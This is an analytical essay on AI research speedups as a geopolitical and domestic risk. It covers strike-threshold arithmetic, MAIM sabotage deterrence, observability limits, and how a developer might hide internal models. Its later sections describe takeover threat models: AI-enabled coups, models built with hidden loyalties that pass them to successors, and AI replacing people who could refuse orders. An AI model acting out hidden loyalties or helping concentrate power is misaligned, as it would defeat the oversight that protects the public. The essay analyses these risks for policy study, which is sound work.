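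Like economic growth, a research speedup is driven by companies trying to make money and keep up with each other, so they might not stop just because a foreign government could see what they were doing. But their own government could slow them down, as it could a weapons program, if it believed that continuing would lead to an attack. Transparency would therefore prevent war only if governments were willing and able to restrain their companies.

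States may also create doubt on purpose. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, modelled two states that start with no secrets, choose how much to arm, and then bargain. They found that each state does best by arming unpredictably, so that the other is unsure of its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If a rival is sure that a state has armed heavily, the rival will offer good terms, but the state could have saved its money and got the same terms. If the rival is sure that the state has saved its money, the rival will demand more. A government could likewise let its rivals suspect a speedup that its developers haven't achieved.

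Some military capabilities work only while they are secret. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, found that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if others could duplicate it and the adversary may be unable to counter it. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives examples from the Cold War. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems in the early 1980s. It kept this secret, apparently because the Soviets could easily have fixed the weakness. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change their procedures.

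Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. After admitting in 1980 that it had stealth technology, the United States apparently fed the Soviets false details about it, according to Green and Long. By 1988, the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

By these tests, a government has little military reason to hide a speedup figure. Several developers are automating their research, and an AI research agent works just as well after a rival hears about it. But Green and Long mainly consider capabilities that make an adversary more cautious. A rival that expects a speedup to leave it permanently behind might become less cautious.

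Secrecy can also leave a government's own officials unprepared. Green and Long report that players in classified war games often don't have access to every secret programme and have to take some capabilities on trust, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". If a president's advisers knew as little about a secret AI project, the president might not realise that the project was what had frightened the other side.

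### How much suspicion is enough

Suppose a state's position is worth 50 now but will fall to 10 if its rival is secretly accelerating. A strike would preserve the position and cost 12. Doing nothing risks a loss of 40, so the state strikes if

suspicion × 40 > 12, or suspicion > 12/40 = 30%.

We assume that the state's suspicions are right on average, so when it sees a 40% chance that a rival is accelerating, the rival is accelerating in 40 cases out of 100. The state might have no other information, have spies who are right 80% of the time, or know for certain whether the rival is accelerating.

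| Suspicion | Complete secrecy | Spies who are right 80% of the time | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No strikes | Strikes in 32% of cases, half of them mistaken | Strikes in 20% of cases, none mistaken |
| 40% | Strikes in every case, 60% of them mistaken | Strikes in 44% of cases, 27% of them mistaken | Strikes in 40% of cases, none mistaken |

Disclosure always prevents mistaken strikes, but it doesn't always reduce the total number of strikes. If a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is accelerating, disclosure cuts strikes by more than half. At 20%, disclosure causes strikes that secrecy would have prevented, because the state learns when its rival is accelerating.

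When a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is accelerating, imperfect spying leads to more strikes than either secrecy or disclosure. Of 100 such rivals, 20 are accelerating. Spies correctly raise the alarm about 16 of them, but also wrongly raise it about 16 of the other 80. Only half of the alarms are correct, but that is enough to justify a strike. A leak or a heavily redacted report could have the same effect.

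The state is better off with disclosure in both rows. At 20% suspicion its position is worth 47.6 on average, compared with 42 under secrecy, and at 40% it is worth 45.2 instead of 38. An accelerating rival is better off with secrecy when suspicion is low, because secrecy protects it from attack. When suspicion is high, secrecy protects neither kind of rival, and one that isn't accelerating has the most to gain from proving that it isn't.

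This example leaves out bargaining. Suppose the accelerating rival would gain the 40 that the worried state would lose, and a strike would take this gain away. Once both know about the acceleration, the worried state can get 38 by striking or 10 by doing nothing. If the rival pays it 30, the worried state has 40 and the rival keeps a gain of 10, so both prefer the payment to a strike. The same is true of any payment between 28 and 40, so disclosure need not lead to any strikes.

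But the worried state has to believe it will be paid, and the rival will have less reason to pay once it is stronger. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes solve this problem by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes agreed to "compensation" for the others. A country with a large speedup could hand over chips or give the worried state access to its best models. Either would be harder to take back than a promise of future payments.

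Secrecy makes bargaining harder. A rival that isn't accelerating has no gain to share, so it would have to convince the worried state that there is nothing to fear. It could invite inspectors, but they might learn its methods or find the weak points in its data centres.

The result also depends on how much the attacker would lose by striking. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres might bring a loss far greater than 40, in which case no amount of suspicion would justify it. Covert sabotage would bring a much smaller loss, but if it had a 25% chance of starting a wider conflict with a further loss of 60, the expected loss would rise from 12 to 27, and the state would need to be more than 67% sure. A mistaken attack is therefore more likely to begin with sabotage than with missiles, and to become a war only if the victim retaliates.

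The victim could also mistake an accident for an attack. The mass crash of training jobs that Claude investigated at Anthropic had an innocent cause, but during an international crisis, officials might have suspected a foreign government first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

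### Deterrence by sabotage

Some analysts think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that controlled the only superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals understand this and watch its progress.
3. They can sabotage its AI projects before it succeeds.
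4. Because each state expects this, none makes a serious attempt to get superintelligence alone.

Rivals could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke each response, to build data centres far from cities, and to develop ways to inspect each other's projects.

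Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. A foreign government can't tell from a speedup figure whether this is happening. A company whose researchers direct every experiment might have a speedup of 3, while a fully automated project with too few chips might have a speedup of 1.5. The government would learn more from the share of research decisions that people still make or review.

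### Can rivals see enough?

MAIM depends heavily on what rivals can see. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible errors. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or the United States might miss a new algorithm that put China far ahead.

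Arnold thinks both errors are likely. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. Progress may come faster than spies can report it, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, because a government can't easily tell whether a foreign agent wants to monitor its progress or steal its methods. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

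Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would help because it gives governments a reason to accept inspections and to warn each other before they escalate.

Governments could sabotage each other without any doctrine, but a doctrine can change how they behave. A government that has publicly threatened to sabotage any intelligence recursion may feel it has to act on weak evidence to keep its threat credible.

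Critics also doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger sabotage. In *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. He adds that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that red lines don't have to be exact. They note that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. This is weak support, because rivals may have held back for other reasons. Everyone would also notice an attack on the grid, whereas a recursion could begin without anyone outside the company knowing.

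### Would the threat work?

Nuclear deterrence works because the victim of an attack can strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this with a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the attacker's loss from acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 for a strike to be worthwhile when π is 50%, and more than 910 when π is 10%. States that can reliably retaliate therefore have little reason to fear a strike from each other.

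In the paper's model of an AI race, a state does not become safe by holding back. If its rival succeeds, the state falls under the rival's power, and if the rival loses control of its AI, the state suffers the catastrophe too. The risk of disaster therefore gives it much less reason to hold back than it would if waiting were safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. Sabotage stops a dangerous project whether or not the victim knows who did it. But fear of retaliation also discourages mistaken attacks. In the earlier example, if anonymous sabotage reduced the harm to the attacking state from 12 to 4, it would act on any suspicion above 10%.

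Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined rival. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state gains little by giving up its AI programme to avoid sabotage, since it would lose the programme either way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects sabotage to slow AI development but not end it. If developers became good at protecting themselves against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks, which would be much more dangerous.

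Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a delay would still be useful. A state that had to protect its projects would have less to spend on research and might choose less risky methods. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centres, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. But that evidence could be misleading, because a company worried about thieves would fortify its data centres in much the same way.

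Other analysts would prefer to make states less afraid of falling behind. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

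In the strike example, if the worried state could prepare well enough that its position would fall only to 30, it would strike only if it thought the probability that its rival was accelerating was above 12/20, or 60%. If its position would fall only to 40, it would never strike, even if it were certain that its rival was accelerating. Resilience therefore reduces the danger from both accurate information and mistakes, which neither secrecy nor disclosure can do alone. But nobody knows how well a country could prepare for a rival's superintelligence.

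### What the United States and China can see of each other

China probably knows more about American AI progress than the United States knows about China's. American developers publish a lot about their progress, and Chinese officials can read METR's report and Anthropic's prospectus. Arnold also thought in 2025 that weak security made American companies easier to spy on than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a state that can watch people and organisations with few legal limits.

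The United States can download and test many of the leading Chinese models, but this reveals little about the research behind them. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a report that Arnold quotes. DeepSeek had already previewed the model two months earlier, so a secret speedup would be even easier to miss.

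The two governments may therefore face different dangers. American officials are more likely to overestimate or underestimate a Chinese speedup. Chinese officials may judge an American speedup fairly accurately and still see it as a threat, because they can't be sure how the United States would use its advantage. More disclosure by Chinese developers would make American misjudgments less likely, but more disclosure by American developers would do less to reassure Chinese officials, and could alarm them further if it showed that the American lead was about to grow.

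*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before very capable AI exists or from the race itself. Better information would mainly reduce the ambiguity.

### When claims alarm as much as silence

When a company boasts to investors, foreign governments hear it too. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that, with AI helping to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They argue that states can't base their security on the hope that such companies are wrong.

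An empty boast could be enough to cause a strike. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is accelerating, and the rival's leading company then announces a breakthrough. Suppose also that companies that are accelerating always make such announcements, and that half of the others do too. Of 100 such rivals, 20 would be accelerating and announce a breakthrough, and 40 would announce one without accelerating. The announcement therefore raises the state's estimate to 20/60, or 33%, which is above the 30% threshold for a strike.

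Silence would have the same effect if accelerating companies were twice as likely as others to stop publishing. The effect of a behavior depends on how much more common it is among accelerating rivals than among others, so a government that has heard many empty boasts should give less weight to the next one.

A state might also try to avoid sabotage by spreading false evidence that it is behind in AI. Arnold considers this rational but warns that it would be destabilising if the other side found out. The other side would then have no reason to believe the state's later denials, even true ones.

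A trustworthy evaluator could undo the damage from a false alarm. Suppose it clears 90% of the companies that aren't accelerating and 20% of those that are. If it clears the company that made the boast, suspicion falls from 33% to 10%. But Chinese officials might not trust an American evaluator, especially if the company had redacted most of the evidence. Inspectors from both countries, or from a third, would be more convincing.

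Any such arrangement would need an agreement between governments, and there is little public sign of one. The known exchanges between the United States and China on AI in 2026 mostly concerned distillation, which the two sides were still arguing about in September. The existing proposals came from outside government, such as the AI Futures Project's plan for the two countries to regulate frontier AI together.

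Governments could begin with a much smaller step by telling each other in confidence how fast their leading developers were improving their models and how much of the research people still directed, without describing any methods. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest ways to check where chips are and to use AI systems to help inspect data centres, though these checks would not by themselves confirm a speedup. If the figures were similar, both governments could worry a little less. If one country was far ahead and extending its lead, the other would want some protection against what came next, which the figures alone could not provide.

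## Could one developer gain decisive power by hiding its speedup?

A hidden speedup could also threaten people in the developer's own country. Suppose a company keeps its best model for internal use. The model speeds up the company's research, the next model speeds it up more, and the company pulls further ahead. Rivals, regulators and legislators don't know this, so they do nothing until the company, or a few people inside it, could successfully defy the government.

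### How fast a hidden lead could grow

Suppose a developer and its only rival start level. If the developer has a constant speedup of 2 and the rival stays at the old pace, the developer's lead grows each year by the amount of progress that used to take a year.

The lead grows much faster if the speedup itself keeps rising. Let the developer start at the old pace and double it every six months. After t years its pace is 4^t times the old one, and its total progress, in years at the old pace, is

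(4^t − 1) ÷ ln 4, where ln 4 is about 1.386.

| Time since the start | Developer's pace | Developer's progress | Rival's progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.2 years | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 18 months | 8 | 5.0 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 years | 16 | 10.8 years | 2 years | 8.8 years |

More than half of the developer's progress comes in the last six months. A regulator who checked after a year would find a 14-month lead and might reasonably decide to wait.

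These numbers are only illustrative, and the last row would be very hard to reach because of chips. In the earlier example, chips and better methods each double effective compute once in a normal year, so a pace of 16 means 32 doublings a year. If chips still supply only one, better methods must supply the other 31. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, researchers would then have to work 31², or 961, times as fast as before, even if ideas did not get harder to find. The company would need an enormous number of AI researchers, or a way to learn far more from each experiment.

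In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues work through a milder case. They assume that better methods normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and that an AI researcher lowers this to a ninth. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but a year's progress then takes six months, which is a speedup of 2 in the terms used here. They expect progress to speed up again each time the company puts a better system to work on its research.

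### From a lead to power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how someone might turn such a lead into political power. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would weaken this check.

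Exclusive access is one way to exploit that. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's next model. They might begin with a legitimate project and drift into using the model for their own ends, such as planning strategy, manipulating opponents or breaking into military computer systems. Corporate wrongdoing usually involves many employees and leaves written evidence, but this group would need hardly anyone else. Secrecy gives them time, because outsiders who knew how far ahead the model was could repair their own systems, demand comparable models or insist that someone independent read the logs.

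A developer could also build hidden loyalties into its models, so that they behave normally but serve one person's interests when it matters. Governments and armies might then buy them. A model that helped train its successors could pass the loyalty on. Hiding the speedup would help the developer less here, because publishing a speedup of 4 wouldn't reveal whom its models obey. To find the loyalty, an auditor would have to examine the models and how the company trained them. But outsiders who don't know that models are largely building their successors may not think to ask for an audit of each generation.

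A head of government wouldn't need a lead in AI to replace people who could refuse orders. They could put openly sold AI systems throughout the army and the civil service and have them obey only the leadership. A hidden speedup makes this more dangerous because it leaves less warning. Legislators who think AI is ten years away from running a military unit probably won't have decided whose orders it should follow.

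Stix and colleagues add that a company could gain this kind of power without anyone planning it. A government might rely so heavily on the company's models for advice and critical operations that it could no longer act against the company's wishes. They also suggest a developer could build new weapons in secret or convert an industrial advantage into military force. But factories take time to build and are hard to hide, so a secret attempt would more likely depend on hacking or on AI systems the government already used.

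Both works describe possibilities, and neither gives an example of a developer that has tried any of this.

### How long developers keep models to themselves

The argument depends on a gap between the AI systems a company has and the ones outsiders know about. Such gaps exist, but outsiders can measure them only after they have ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally.

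*How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research post by Buck, contains several examples, and Stix and colleagues give others. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives a recent one.

| Model | Known delay |
|---|---|
| An Anthropic model from May 2022 | An employee said it was as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six months later |
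| GPT-4 | Six months of internal use before release, or about seven from the end of pretraining |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | Finished in late 2022, made public in early 2024 |
| o1 | At least ten months from an early version to release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A month of internal use before Anthropic published test results, by Buck's account; at least six weeks before the announcement, by Maheshwari and colleagues' |

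The delays don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview soon after its staff began using it, but didn't let the public use it. The delay before the announcement matters more to someone worried about a secret lead than the delay before public release.

Buck estimated in 2026 that a job at a frontier developer would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers, though nobody has done a proper survey. Competition had shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, because a company that held back a finished model risked losing customers to a rival.

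A lag of 2.5 months hides more progress as research speeds up. At a speedup of 2, it hides progress that would have taken five months at the earlier pace. At the end of the two-year illustration, it would hide 2.9 years' worth. Buck also expects the lag to grow if one company's AI puts it well ahead of its competitors, because the company would then feel less pressure to release anything.

Many researchers expect the same. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people clearly addressed whether developers would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. One suggested that a company would never release its largest model, but would use it to train cheaper ones for customers. The sample is too small to give a precise forecast.

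To close the gap, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. This goes further than internal model transparency, which would open unreleased models only to researchers at competing developers. Patel's rule would prevent a company from secretly building one generation of models on top of another. But some models may be too dangerous to release, and the rule would then bar the company from using them for research at all. A company facing a foreign rival would not welcome that restriction, though supporters of a slowdown might.

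### What could give the company away

Computing power is the most visible sign of a developer's ambitions, but Stix and colleagues argue that if better software drives the acceleration, a company may need no new hardware, so outsiders would get no warning. The company could also move chips from serving customers to research. If it raised research's share of its chips from a quarter to three quarters, research on methods would go about 1.7 (√3) times as fast with the same researchers. Customers would notice higher prices or tighter usage limits, unless the company could serve them with smaller models that were just as good.

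It would help if developers reported what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal models, as Charnock and colleagues propose. They worry that publishing a sharp rise could push competitors to automate faster, so they would keep the most sensitive figures confidential.

Close rivals would also limit the lead. Suppose the rival in the illustration starts accelerating three months after the leader and then follows the same path. After two years, it has made 7.7 years' worth of progress at the former pace, against the leader's 10.8. The lead is then 3.1 years instead of 8.8, which is still large even though the rival is never more than three months behind on the calendar. Nobody knows whether a three-year lead would be enough to overpower anyone, especially if the rival's models were helping with the defence.

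A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, argues that other developers are unlikely to stay far behind Mythos, because AI capabilities have always spread quickly. It adds that this spread creates a different danger, since attacking important computer systems would then take fewer people.

Developers' need for money is a strong reason to expect them to release their models. According to the policy analyst Dean Ball (quoted in Willison 2026), developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors match it, so every week of delay is expensive. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could still earn money by selling weaker models, or by giving a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms, limited access to better ones. The essay's guess is that a secret period of explosive progress might cost $10 billion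 to $100 billion, within a range from $70 million to $2 trillion. Anthropic's November share sale raised a sum within that range, but the money came from public investors who had just read that its progress had doubled. A company that hid its best work would have less to show investors.

Competition and the need for money are both strongest while the lead is small. Once a company is far ahead, even its second-best model may outsell everyone else's, and it can keep the best one to itself without losing customers.

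One commenter on the essay doubted that progress would jump suddenly enough for a developer to pull ahead in secret, since AI has improved gradually and competition makes each improvement less valuable. The reply was that progress can be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If the developer in the illustration released its best model every six months, successive releases would bring 0.7, 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years of progress. Outsiders would see the gains double with each release and have at least a year's warning. The danger is greatest if the developer stops releasing its best models early on, though a sudden stop by a leading developer would also attract attention.

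### Would employees speak up?

People at the leading developers often talked to the press in 2026. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about the dangers of unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that its next model would go first to a small group of partners, and the press had the story by the next day (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO*).

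Automation could make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would know them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any month. If 500 people know, it will almost certainly come out within six months. If only 20 know, the secret has about a 55% chance of lasting that long. The company would not have to keep its secret for long, because its lead grows from 3.5 to 8.8 years in the last six months of the illustration.

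*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes how a company might go from 500 people to 20. It could have AI systems do the work of most of its researchers and move those researchers to other projects, avoiding a suspicious wave of departures. Managers can monitor AI workers constantly, erase their memories and keep them from leaving the building. The company could also use AI to monitor employees' computers for signs of a leak. The essay still describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely.

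People might also dismiss an anonymous leak as more hype. One commenter pointed out that a company could spread false leaks to make true ones less believable. Another thought an employee would need logs, internal papers or extensive correspondence as proof, which are the materials that confidentiality agreements protect.

The law offers such employees limited help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal yet (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. As of August 2026, Congress was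 still considering federal protection.

California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing some employees for reporting catastrophic risks. Late amendments narrowed the group it covers and weakened its safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who sees a research agent's results but doesn't work on safety may not qualify. Even a safety researcher, to be protected for reporting a speedup, would have to connect it to a danger the law recognises.

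So employees are a fairly good check on a large company that still depends on them, but a much weaker one on a company that has automated most of its research. A law passed now would help most if it covered everyone who works with internal models and let them report a large undisclosed speedup to a regulator, even if nobody had broken a rule.

### Telling only the executive

A developer could address some of these worries by telling the government about its speedup in confidence. In the United States, this would usually mean telling the executive branch (the president and the agencies the president directs). Officials could then inspect or restrict the company before it became too powerful.

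But the executive branch also commands the army and the police, and the company has AI that could replace people who might refuse orders. If only the company and the executive branch know about the speedup, the two may work together to seize power instead of one supervising the other. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count both heads of government and company executives as possible coup plotters. The same danger arises if officials classify the research, because they could then prosecute an employee who told Congress or the public without permission.

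The June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came from the executive branch, with no involvement from Congress. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", the German broadcaster DW reported. There is no public evidence that officials wanted the models for their own political use.

Keeping the executive uninformed would be a poor solution, since no other part of government can act as quickly. A developer could instead inform several bodies that don't answer to the same person, such as congressional committees, state regulators and outside evaluators. If each has a 20% chance of joining in an abuse or ignoring it, the risk that nobody objects falls from 20% when the developer informs one body to 0.8% (0.2³) when it informs three that decide independently. In practice they would not be fully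 independent, particularly if the president's party controlled the committees.

Some of this already happens, because the confidential quarterly summaries that California requires don't pass through the White House. But in the last three months of the illustration, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 3.4 years at its former pace, so a quarterly summary could miss nearly everything important. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would keep up with rapid progress better.

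These bodies could learn little from a speedup figure alone about whether someone was gathering power. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers also report roughly how many employees can use each internal model and how senior they are. If only a dozen executives could use a company's best model, a legislator would have good reason to ask why. A rival would learn nothing from the report about how to build the model.
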